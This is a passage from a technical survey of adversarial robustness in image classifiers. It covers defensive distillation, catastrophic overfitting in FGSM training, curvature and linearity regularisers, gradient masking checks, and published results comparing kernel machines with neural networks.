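Gradient attacks can stall in the same way on a network with entirely ordinary units. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defence that changes only the training. It divides the logits by a constant T, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
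2. Record the probabilities that it gives to each class for every training image.
3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities, again at temperature T.
4. Use the second network with T = 1.

The aim was to make the second network overfit less, since probabilities such as 80% for a 7 and 20% for a 1 contain more information than a single label. On one network, an attack's success rate fell from 95% to below 0.5%. Papernot and colleagues attributed the drop to gradients shrinking by a factor of 10³⁰. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also worked against FGSM.

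In the same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the tiny gradients to the change in temperature. A network that trains with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. Removing the division after training sends these large logits straight into softmax. On MNIST, the average sum of the absolute logits was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

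With two classes and a gap g between the logits, the slope of the probability with respect to the gap is roughly exp(−g) once g is large. A gap of 4 gives a slope of about 0.018. A gap of 73 reduces the slope by the reported factor of 10³⁰, and a gap of 400 gives a slope of about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so at a gap of 400 the computed gradient is exactly zero. Because the sign of zero is zero, FGSM then returns the original image.

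The attack in the original tests, which changes a few pixels to fully black or white, needs a further explanation because its published form uses the gradient of the logits, which does not vanish. This form treats equal changes in logits as equally important, whatever the logits' starting values. Raising a logit from −100 to −90 leaves that class's probability at practically zero, whereas lowering the top logit from 10 to 0 can change the prediction. Larger logits make this error worse. Papernot and colleagues told Carlini and Wagner that they had instead used the softmax output when attacking distilled networks, and the gradients of that output do vanish.

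Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack mainly by dividing the logits by T again before computing the gradient of the softmax output. This does not change which class has the largest logit, so any image that changes the rescaled network's prediction also changes the distilled network's. They also replaced the rule for choosing pixels with a simpler one. At T = 100, where the original attack succeeded on 0.45% of images, the new one succeeded on 96.4% and changed about 36 pixels on average. On a network trained without distillation, it succeeded on 86% and changed 45. Carlini and Wagner caution that they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, so the comparison does not show that distillation makes a network weaker.

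Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, followed this with three stronger attacks, which respectively limit the number of changed pixels, the total distance and the largest change to any pixel. Each succeeded on every image, with or without distillation. They also made adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence, and these misled the distilled network too, without any need for its gradient. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), a follow-up to the original proposal, acknowledges that attackers can evade the defence and presents a modified version.

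The failure of distillation also bears on the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner note that if these examples lay in blind spots created by overfitting in a very non-linear network, distillation might have removed them. If near-linearity causes them, there is little reason to expect distillation to help, because softer labels don't change the units.

De Alfaro cited distillation as a precedent for the failure of FGSM on his own RBFI networks. But repairing the gradient made the distilled network as easy to attack as an ordinary one, while the RBFI network's accuracy fell from 93.27% to 78.92%. A stalled attack is therefore no evidence that a network is non-linear, since saturation in the last step of an ordinary classifier is enough to stall one. Carlini and Wagner advise anyone who proposes a defence to find out why existing attacks fail on it and to look for an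 argument that nobody can adapt those attacks to defeat it.

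## Networks that become non-linear when trained against one-step attacks

De Alfaro built resistance to gradient attacks into a network's units, but training can produce similar resistance without changing the architecture. In adversarial training, a network learns to classify attacked images correctly while the attack adapts to its changing weights. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on FGSM examples of digits in 2014, its error on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

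The 17.9% error rate covers only the attack that the network trained on. FGSM examples made for a normally trained network caused slightly more errors, 19.6%, so an attacker without access to the network's gradient did better than one who had it. The 1.7-point gap is weak evidence that the gradient had become misleading, and none of these tests used a multi-step attack. Later researchers tested multi-step attacks and found that networks trained against one-step attacks can lose nearly all their accuracy.

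### How one full step can miss the peak

Follow the straight line from an image to its FGSM example, and let t be the change per pixel, from 0 to ε. Suppose the loss along this line is

loss(t) = 4t(ε − t)/ε²

The slope at t = 0 is 4/ε, so the first-order prediction of the loss after the full step is 4. The actual loss at t = ε is 0, the same as at the start. The loss peaks at 1 when t = ε/2, where the correct class has a probability of 37%. As in the two-unit network, FGSM steps past the peak, while PGD finds it by taking smaller steps. The initial gradient is steep here, unlike when an attack stalls on flat units, but the slope changes too much during the full step for FGSM to find the peak.

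A network with this loss does perfectly in FGSM training. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that training against a one-step attack therefore has two very different ideal solutions. The network can have a low loss for every perturbation within the budget, or only for the one the attack produces. They called the second solution a degenerate minimum.

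### Curved loss near the data

To see which solution training finds, Tramèr and colleagues examined an Inception v3 network that an earlier team had trained on ImageNet against a variant of FGSM. This variant takes one step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The table gives error rates for changes of up to 16/256 per pixel.

| Attack | Normal training | One-step adversarial training |
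|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One gradient step, computed on another network | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The one-step attack used in training raises the network's error only 4.6 percentage points above its error on clean images. But the error rises to 64.8% if the attack uses half of the allowed perturbation on a random step before computing the gradient. This works better than two gradient steps, so a random direction is a better first step than the gradient at the original image.

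Adversarial training raised the average gradient length from 0.10 to 0.17, so flatness does not explain the failure. The training did make the gradient less informative. The one-step attack achieved 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found on the normal network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained network.

FGSM computes its step from the correct label, so a network might also learn to detect the label from the perturbation. In their MNIST experiments, Tramèr and colleagues ruled this out by using the network's predicted class instead. For one convolutional network, the loss FGSM achieved still fell from 17% to 0% of the loss the iterative attack achieved.

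To fix this, they took some of the training attacks from other networks with fixed weights, since the network in training cannot weaken those attacks by making its own loss more non-linear. The highest error under attacks transferred from unseen networks fell from 40.8% to 34.0%. Attacks that used the network's own gradient after a random step, or over several steps, were about as effective as before.

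### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter showed in *Fast is better than free* (2020) that FGSM training can still work, and that small changes determine whether it does. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 and tested it with 50-step PGD from ten random starts.

| Training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
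| FGSM from a random start | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven steps of PGD | not stated | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The best FGSM version took 12 minutes to train, compared with 69 for PGD. FGSM training can provide real robustness. Wong and colleagues calculated the exact robust accuracy of small MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, without relying on any attack, and found 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

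A network gains robustness for many epochs (passes through the training data) and then suddenly loses it, with accuracy under PGD dropping to 0%. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD collapses on the training images too, so the network is overfitting to the attack used in training rather than to particular images. For the first configuration in the table, stopping training before the collapse preserved 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but clean accuracy was then only 71.14%.

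Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps by producing more varied training examples. Plain FGSM moves every pixel by exactly ε, whereas a random start also yields smaller changes. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tested this by making PGD training move every pixel by the full ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so this variety isn't essential.

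Their simpler explanation is that a random start shortens the average perturbation. With a random start and a step of 10/255, the average perturbation is as long as a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. Plain FGSM with that shorter step reached 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start, while the full step of 8/255 reached 36.35%. All three runs used early stopping. Shorter steps usually have a smaller linearisation error. In the one-dimensional example, a step of 7ε/8 reaches a loss of 0.44, while the full step reaches 0.

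Shortening the step only raises the perturbation budget at which training fails. With a random start and a step of 1.25ε, training worked for budgets up to 9/255, but at 10/255 the network ended with 0% robust accuracy.

### Gradient alignment

To track local linearity during training, Andriushchenko and Flammarion defined gradient alignment as

average of cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The average runs over images x and random changes η of at most ε per pixel. Alignment is 1 if the loss is linear throughout the budget and near 0 if the gradients are almost perpendicular.

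In a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM at 8/255, the collapse happened around epoch 23. Within an epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05, which means the typical angle between gradients widened from 18° to 87°. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the average loss under FGSM, so the one-step attack had been almost as effective as the many-step one.

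Alignment was already high (0.85) before training, so FGSM training starts with a network on which FGSM works well, and the non-linearity develops later.

The collapse can happen even in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, which are small patterns that the layer compares with every patch of the image. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise. Setting this filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to its pre-collapse level of 0.71.

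On a clean image, this filter gives mostly negative values, so most of its ReLUs are off. Slight noise switches on nearly half of them. If all these units have equal output weights, the cosine between the filter's two gradients is

units on in both cases / √(units on before × units on after)

If 4 of 100 units are on before and 50 are on after, the cosine is at most 4/√200 = 0.28. It is 0.14 if only two of the original four stay on. In deep networks, the researchers could not identify particular filters responsible for the collapse.

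GradAlign, a remedy for this collapse, adds a multiple of (1 − alignment) to the FGSM training loss. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at budgets of 24/255 and 32/255 and in training runs of up to 200 epochs, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM training. Its success is good evidence that losing alignment is part of the failure rather than a harmless side effect.

On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, the version with a random start collapsed after three epochs while the plain version did not, the reverse of what happened on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat these runs with different random seeds.

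### Penalising curvature

If FGSM training fails when the loss becomes curved, penalizing curvature directly might make a network robust without any adversarial examples. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, after finding that successful adversarial training makes the loss less curved. They continued training a normal CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples and compared attacks before and after, with a budget of 4/255. Before, accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM but 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. Afterwards, it was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD, so a single step worked nearly as well as twenty on the more robust network.

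They then derived bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, treating the loss near x as quadratic. Let g be the length of the gradient, ν the largest curvature in any direction, and c the rise in loss needed to change the prediction. If ν is positive, the distance is at least

(g/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

and it equals this value when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. With c = 1, the formula gives these distances:

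| Slope g | No curvature | Curvature of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.68 |

Reducing the slope tenfold means an attacker must move ten times as far to raise a straight loss by the same amount, but it hardly helps with a curved loss, because the slope grows again within a short distance. An attacker who uses only the starting gradient would also greatly overestimate the distance in the bottom right cell.

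Their method, curvature regularisation (CURE), penalises

‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

where z is a vector of length 1 in the FGSM direction and h sets the distance over which the gradient should stay constant. After 20 epochs of this training, a ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 36.3% at 8/255, up from 0.0%. Full adversarial training reached 43.7%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 81.2%, a cost similar to that of adversarial training.

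Since a curved loss can stall an attack, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked whether stronger attacks would remove the gain. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered a larger network's robust accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. The network's accuracy was 44.5% under an attack that needs no gradient.

"Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa" concludes that lower curvature is the main reason adversarial training works, but its experiment does not isolate curvature. Halving the gradient everywhere would also cut CURE's penalty to a quarter, so CURE may reduce the slope of the loss as well as its curvature. GradAlign avoids this ambiguity by comparing only the directions of gradients, but it relies on FGSM training to lower the slope.

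### Penalising linearisation error

Qin and colleagues separated slope from curvature explicitly. For every change d within the budget, they proved that

|L(x + d) − L(x)| ≤ |∇L(x)·d| + γ(ε, x)

where γ is the largest linearisation error in the budget. The inequality follows from adding and subtracting the first-order prediction. The first term on the right is small if the slope is small, and the second is small if the slope is nearly constant. Their method, the local linearity regulariser (LLR), penalises both. It uses a few PGD steps to find the change d with the largest linearisation error, then penalises that error and the size of the predicted change ∇L(x)·d.

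The number of steps in ordinary adversarial training strongly affected γ. On CIFAR-10, one or two steps of PGD gave a γ of around 10 and a robust accuracy of 0%, while four or more steps gave a γ of around 0.1 and a robust accuracy of about 46%. LLR needed fewer steps. A network trained with two steps to reduce only γ reached 44.5% under the researchers' strongest attack, compared with 0% for two-step adversarial training.

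On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR with two steps reached 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. LLR trained in 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware and had higher clean accuracy, at 72.7% compared with 69.2%. The comparison uses only 1,000 test images and omits the strongest attack, which would have been too slow with a thousand classes. At 16/255, both methods had about 6% robust accuracy, and LLR had lower clean accuracy, at 51.2% compared with 64.1%.

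### A small slope and a constant slope

These results need not contradict the 2014 view that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, although Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues present them as evidence for the opposite view. A linear function is vulnerable when its slope is large, and a slope can be constant without being large.

The two sides also apply the word "linear" to different quantities. The 2014 argument concerns the logits, while CURE and LLR make the loss more linear. In the linear digit classifier described earlier, an attack moves the gap between two logits from 4.9 to −4.9. The logits are exactly linear, but the loss rises from 0.007 to 4.91, whereas extrapolating from its gradient at the original image gives only 0.08. LLR would therefore penalise this classifier heavily.

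A short argument shows why a nearly linear loss must also be fairly flat if the network classifies the image well. The budget allows −d whenever it allows d, and cross-entropy is never negative. Hence L(x) − ∇L(x)·d + γ cannot be negative either, and the predicted rise ∇L(x)·d is at most L(x) + γ. Putting this into the inequality of Qin and colleagues gives

L(x + d) ≤ 2L(x) + 2γ

If the loss at x and γ are both 0.1, the loss cannot exceed 0.4 anywhere within the budget, so the correct class keeps a probability of at least 67%. Qin and colleagues derived a different bound with the same implication, that a small γ also limits the slope. In practice they can only estimate γ with a gradient search, which might miss the largest error, so a trained network does not have this guarantee.

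A robust classifier still has to be non-linear over longer distances. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a deep network can be constant near each training point while giving different outputs at different points, but a linear model cannot. Successful adversarial training makes the network's loss flatter and straighter within the perturbation budget, but still lets its output change between one class and another.

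### What starts the collapse

Researchers agree that catastrophic overfitting involves a loss of local linearity, but work from 2025 and 2026 still gives different explanations for what starts it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points to training examples whose loss falls after an FGSM step meant to raise it. This happens when the loss bends slightly further than in the one-dimensional example. A few of these training examples appear before the collapse, and a penalty that suppresses them prevents the collapse. However, they may be an early symptom rather than the cause, since the loss must already be curved to produce them.

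*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that after the collapse, the network has almost completely lost the features shared by several classes. The evidence compares networks before and after the collapse, so losing these features could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns a special response to a trigger pattern. In this case, the trigger would be the attack's perturbation.

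Very different remedies work, so the success of any one of them is only weak evidence for a particular explanation of the collapse. *SORA* (2026) lists methods that add noise and others that adapt the step size. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) adapts the norm that limits the perturbation, and reports no collapse in any tested configuration at a perturbation limit of 8/255, with almost no extra computation.

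*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed record of the event, using weights saved every 100 batches from an FGSM-trained network. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A finer record showed that the FGSM and PGD directions began to diverge 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. A three-step attack could not serve as a warning, because accuracy under it rose to 86% as the network lost its real robustness.

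Pan also saved a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout this period. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness. He concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so training doesn't push them back. The nearly constant loss is hard to reconcile with the jump in FGSM accuracy from 43.5% to 86.7% that Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported, unless the network became much more confident in its remaining wrong predictions.

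A possible remedy, based on this account, is to reset the weights to their average whenever robustness drops. Adding this reset to a one-step method that otherwise collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs prevented every collapse. The method reached 50.45% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

However, the reset fails on plain FGSM training, where Pan made his detailed measurements. He attributes this to a persistent bias in the drift, which eventually shifts the average too. A flat training loss can explain why the weights do not return, but not why they keep moving in one direction. The degenerate minimum does not directly cause that movement either. As Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014, the derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it is defined, so FGSM training treats each perturbation as fixed and does not directly reward the network for weakening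 the next attack.

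## Kernel machines, and how to tell robustness from a stalled attack

Networks trained on one-step attacks can look robust only because the attack is weak, and kernel machines may too. In tests from 2026, kernel machines kept much more accuracy under attack than ordinary networks did. But their output can be almost flat over large parts of the input space, so the attacks may have stalled. Several checks can help distinguish real robustness from a stalled attack.

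### What a kernel machine computes

A kernel machine has the same form as the kernel regression that matches infinitely wide networks:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ·K(x, xᵢ)

Here the xᵢ are the training inputs, K is the kernel and the αᵢ are the fitted coefficients. With several classes, each training input has one coefficient per class. If r is the distance between the two inputs, the two most common kernels are

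Gaussian: exp(−r²/2σ²)

Laplacian: exp(−r/σ)

where σ is the width, or length scale. The classifier of Gaussian RBF units that grows unsure far from its training data is one example of a kernel machine.

The output f is linear in the coefficients, so doubling them all doubles f. This linearity makes training simple. Kernel ridge regression (KRR) minimises squared error by solving one set of linear equations. Kernel logistic regression (KLR) minimises cross-entropy, and a kernel SVM is trained to separate the classes by a wide margin. The input x enters only through a distance inside an exponential, so the output is nonlinear in x.

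### How width sets the slope

The Gaussian kernel is flat at its centre and nearly flat far from it. It is steepest at r = σ, where its slope is 0.61/σ. The Laplacian kernel has a sharp peak at its centre, where the slope is 1/σ, and flattens from there. With fixed coefficients, halving the width doubles the steepest slope and makes the kernel fade over half the distance.

However, training adjusts the coefficients to suit the kernel's width. For example, suppose there are two training examples on a line, x = 1 with target 1 and x = −1 with target −1. A Gaussian kernel machine can fit both exactly with f(x) = α(K(x, 1) − K(x, −1)).

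| Width σ | α | Slope at x = 1 | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.54 | 0.77 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.003 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 10⁻²⁰ | 3.0 |

All three classifiers have their class boundary at x = 0, so they are equally robust. But extrapolating linearly from the gradient at x = 1 makes the ones with narrower kernels look more robust, because it puts the boundary 1.3 units away for the widest kernel, about 370 for the middle one and 10²⁰ for the narrowest.

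The gradient can also lead an attack away from the boundary. Suppose an attack starts at x = 1.1 and moves in the direction that lowers f. With σ = 2 it moves left and reaches the boundary. With σ = 0.2 the nearby centre determines the slope, so the attack moves right, where f decays towards zero without changing sign. It fails even though there are adversarial examples 1.1 units to the left of its starting point.

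### Five warning signs

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, listed five results that suggest an attack has failed to find adversarial examples that exist:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative attack can reach every point that the single step can, so it has probably become stuck at a local maximum of the loss.
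- An attack without access to the model's gradients succeeds more often than one with access. An attacker who knows everything about the model could always run the other attack, and so should never do worse.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. Random changes mostly cancel out in many dimensions, so a useful gradient should easily beat them.
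- An attack with an unlimited budget leaves some accuracy. The attacker could simply replace the image with one from another class.
- A much larger budget barely increases the attack's success. It permits every change that the smaller budget permits, and many more.

For the fourth check, a budget of 0.5 can replace an unlimited one when pixels lie between 0 and 1, because it lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier then gives every image the same answer, so its accuracy cannot exceed 10% with ten equally common classes.

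Athalye and colleagues caution that these signs may not appear in every case of gradient masking. De Alfaro's RBFI network, for example, passed the first check, but attacks using pseudogradients tripled its error.

### The audit of published defences

The researchers examined nine defences from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018. All nine were said to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the model, but none came with a proof. Seven depended on attackers being unable to use the model's gradients directly. Some contained steps with no derivative, some added randomness, and some ran such long computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. The other two defences, which both used adversarial training, held up.

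One of the seven, thermometer encoding, was meant to make networks less linear. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The code changes only when the pixel crosses a threshold, and its slope is zero everywhere else. But with ten levels, raising a pixel by 0.031 crosses a threshold about 31% of the time, so an attacker can still change many codes.

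With adversarial training, the encoding appeared to give 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Examples transferred from another network reduced this to 67%, which is the second warning sign. Athalye and colleagues then kept the thresholds when computing the output but replaced them with smooth ramps when computing the gradient. This method, which they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), uses the same principle as de Alfaro's pseudogradients. BPDA reduced accuracy to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

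*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites k-WTA, a more recent defence that selects the k largest activations, as another method that researchers later found to obscure its gradients.

Athalye and colleagues recommend designing a new attack for each defence, and counting an image as correctly classified only if it survives every attack. If two attacks each succeed on 40% of the images, accuracy under either one alone is 60%. If they succeed on entirely different images, accuracy under both together is 20%.

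### How kernel machines compare with networks

In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compared KRR, KLR and kernel SVMs with fully connected networks and two convolutional networks, the small LeNet-5 and the much larger WRN-28-10. Most of their tests used FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits). They attacked each model with 100 steps of PGD and with AutoPGD, the part of AutoAttack that adapts its step size, and reported the lower of the two accuracies. Counting an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly under both attacks could have given lower figures.

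They report that kernel machines lose accuracy more slowly than normally trained networks, with leads of up to 40 percentage points on ten-class tasks and 70 on two-class tasks. Gaussian KLR had the largest two-class lead, over a fully connected network, when telling T-shirts from bags at a budget of 20/255. The table gives ten-class accuracy under PGD.

| Model | Fashion, clean | Fashion, 8/255 | Fashion, 20/255 | KMNIST, clean | KMNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, 20/255 |
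|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 30.7% |
| LeNet-5 | 90.5% | 26.9% | 0.2% | 95.5% | 87.3% | 57.6% |
| Laplacian KRR | 90.3% | 66.3% | 30.4% | 92.6% | 86.7% | 69.5% |
| Laplacian KLR | 88.2% | 73.0% | 48.2% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 62.6% |
| Gaussian SVM | 89.6% | 50.7% | 8.3% | 93.1% | 83.0% | 49.5% |

On FashionMNIST, Laplacian KRR matches LeNet on clean inputs and leads it by 39 points at 8/255. On KMNIST, both convolutional networks are more accurate than every kernel machine in the table at 8/255, and only the Laplacian ones overtake LeNet at 20/255. A model that loses accuracy more slowly can therefore still be less accurate, especially at small budgets.

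The choice of kernel does not explain the results either. At 40/255 on KMNIST, Yadav and colleagues report 73.4% for Gaussian KLR, compared with 12.5% for Gaussian KRR and 16.2% for a Gaussian SVM. (Another of their tables gives 3.9% for the SVM.) All three use the same kernel, so the difference must come from the training loss, the settings or the attack.

### Distances for individual images

Average accuracy could hide large differences between images, so Yadav and colleagues chose 388 FashionMNIST test images that every model classified correctly and estimated the smallest change that would fool each model on each image. They searched by bisection, lowering the maximum allowed change when AutoAttack succeeded and raising it when the attack failed.

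For most of these images, KRR needed a larger change than a fully connected network did. For the median image, KLR needed a larger change than networks trained on adversarial examples, even though it had no such training. On 423 KMNIST images, the median change for KLR was nearly twice as large as for those networks. Each estimate is an upper bound on the true distance, so if an attack stalls on one model and works on another, the ratio of the first model's estimate to the second's will be too high.

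Yadav and colleagues also trained KLR itself to resist attacks by penalising the largest rise in loss that the gradient predicts within the budget, a linear approximation to adversarial training. The resulting model had the largest distances of all. Its accuracy on KMNIST was 88.4% on clean images and 82.4% under attack at 20/255. Training it took about 24 hours, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary KLR. The method needs a twice-differentiable kernel, which rules out the Laplacian.

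### Colour photographs and tables

There is much less evidence on harder data. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, Yadav and colleagues compared a Gaussian kernel with a recursive feature machine (RFM), a kernel machine that also learns which input directions matter.

| Budget | Gaussian kernel | Gaussian RFM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.6% | 82.5% |
| 2/255 | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| 4/255 | 46.0% | 36.1% |
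| 8/255 | 34.4% | 21.3% |
| 55/255 | 13.6% | 1.4% |

Learning features raised accuracy on clean images by 20 points, but the RFM was less accurate than the plain kernel once the perturbation reached 4/255. The plain kernel's slow decline is less impressive than it looks, since it misclassifies 37% of the images before any attack. The plain kernel's width was only 0.05, the narrowest setting in the search, and the gradient-free tests did not include SVHN.

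For CIFAR-10, the researchers tested five pairs of classes and published the gaps between models rather than their accuracies. Kernel machines beat fully connected networks in four of the five pairs, by up to 4 points. LeNet was about as robust as the kernel machines when the attack limited the total length of the change, and more robust when it limited the change to each pixel. Each pair consisted of a vehicle and an animal, such as a ship and a dog, so the test leaves out harder pairs such as cats and dogs.

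Results on tabular data were also mixed. The fully connected network was much more robust than both kernel models at every budget on the Adult dataset, but the RFM was the most robust model on phishing websites, and KRR was the most robust on bank marketing. These accuracies cover only altered records that still satisfied the dataset's rules, so the models may not have been tested on the same records.

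### A check that avoids backpropagation

To look for gradient masking, Yadav and colleagues used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which estimates the gradient from the loss alone. It draws a vector Δ whose entries are randomly +1 or −1 and computes

((L(x + aΔ) − L(x − aΔ)) / 2a)·Δ

for a small number a. When the loss is nearly linear, the fraction is the slope along Δ. Multiplying by Δ gives each pixel its own gradient component plus a random mixture of all the others, and averaging over many draws reduces this noise.

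PGD found more adversarial examples than SPSA on all but one type of model tested, so the researchers concluded that the other types do not mask their gradients. At 8/255 on FashionMNIST, for example, Laplacian KRR kept 66.3% accuracy under PGD and 78.6% under SPSA.

SPSA was too weak here to make that conclusion safe. The attack averaged 16 draws for most models and 32 for KLR. With 784 gradient components of equal size, the noise after 16 draws is seven times as large as the signal, so the estimate gets the sign of each component right only 56% of the time. A step based on those signs raises the loss by only 11% as much as one based on the true gradient. Repeating the step averages out some of the noise, but PGD could still miss many adversarial examples and outperform SPSA.

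SPSA also compares only points close to the current image. The researchers limited a to 0.001, so each pixel changes by at most that much. This smooths over very fine ripples in the loss but does not help where the loss is flat over longer distances. In the example with two training points and σ = 0.2, SPSA would move right from x = 1.1, just as following the true gradient would.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks tuned to networks may make kernel machines look more robust than they are, but they consider this unlikely because the loss surface should be smooth. Smoothness does not rule this out, because the two-point function is smooth and its gradient still leads away from the boundary.

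At a larger budget of 55/255, PGD reduced both the Gaussian and the Laplacian SVM to below 0.3% on FashionMNIST, so it does not stall completely on them. Laplacian KLR still scored 26.0%, down from only 33.8% at 32/255. This slow decline may be genuine, but it resembles the fifth warning sign, and a test at a budget of 0.5 would help show which it is. The evidence is therefore weakest for logistic regression, which has some of the highest scores. The table of SPSA results for Gaussian KLR also omits KMNIST, where the model scored 73.4%.

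### Laplacian random features fail the check

The exception was the Laplacian random-feature classifier. Comparing each input with every training example is slow, so a random-feature classifier approximates the kernel with a large number of random waves:

f(x) = θ·φ(x), with φ(x) = ς(Wx)/√m

Here ς is a fixed wave-like function, W is a random matrix with m rows, and training adjusts only θ. The table shows one such classifier with 50,000 features on KMNIST.

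| Budget | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| 1/255 | 87.2% | 77.1% |
| 8/255 | 84.6% | 30.1% |
| 20/255 | 81.1% | 8.6% |
| 55/255 | 59.4% | 8.0% |

Under PGD, the classifier looks about as robust as a Laplacian kernel machine. But at 8/255, at least 54 of its 84.6 points of accuracy come from PGD failing as an attack. The SPSA figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy, and they level off at 8% instead of reaching zero, so SPSA may be stalling too.

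Yadav and colleagues attribute the failure to the waves' frequencies. The Laplacian kernel requires drawing them from a Cauchy distribution, which produces some extremely high values. A wave of 0.01·sin(10,000x) changes the output by at most 0.01, but its slope can reach 100 and dominate the gradient. SPSA with a = 0.001 measures a slope of at most 5.4 for the same wave, which makes the broader trend easier to detect.

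Random features can closely match a kernel machine's predictions while having very different gradients. With Gaussian random features, whose frequencies are less extreme, PGD lowered accuracy more than SPSA, as it usually does. PGD follows the model's gradients, while SPSA estimates them from the model's outputs. At a perturbation size of 8/255, one FashionMNIST classifier kept 42.9% accuracy under PGD and 49.2% under SPSA.

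### Width and the earlier results on SVMs

Yadav and colleagues report that Gaussian kernels are robust with proper tuning, although they cite a 2021 thesis by Wang which found that SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels are not robust. Their own results are closer to Wang's finding, at least on KMNIST, where the Gaussian SVM had lower accuracy than LeNet at every budget up to 40/255.

Kernel width may explain some of the disagreement. When Yadav and colleagues narrowed Laplacian kernels, the kernels generally became more robust but lost some accuracy on clean inputs. The effect of narrowing Gaussian kernels depended on the dataset. Han and Rubinstein had earlier found that reducing the smoothness of a Gaussian SVM's kernel made the SVM more robust to gradient-descent attacks.

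This could be real robustness, because a very narrow kernel makes the nearest training example dominate the prediction. If the two closest examples are at distances of 1 and 1.2, a Laplacian kernel gives the second 82% of the first one's weight when σ = 1, but only 2% when σ = 0.05. The classifier then behaves like a nearest-neighbour rule, whose boundary runs midway between examples of different classes and so stays as far from both as possible.

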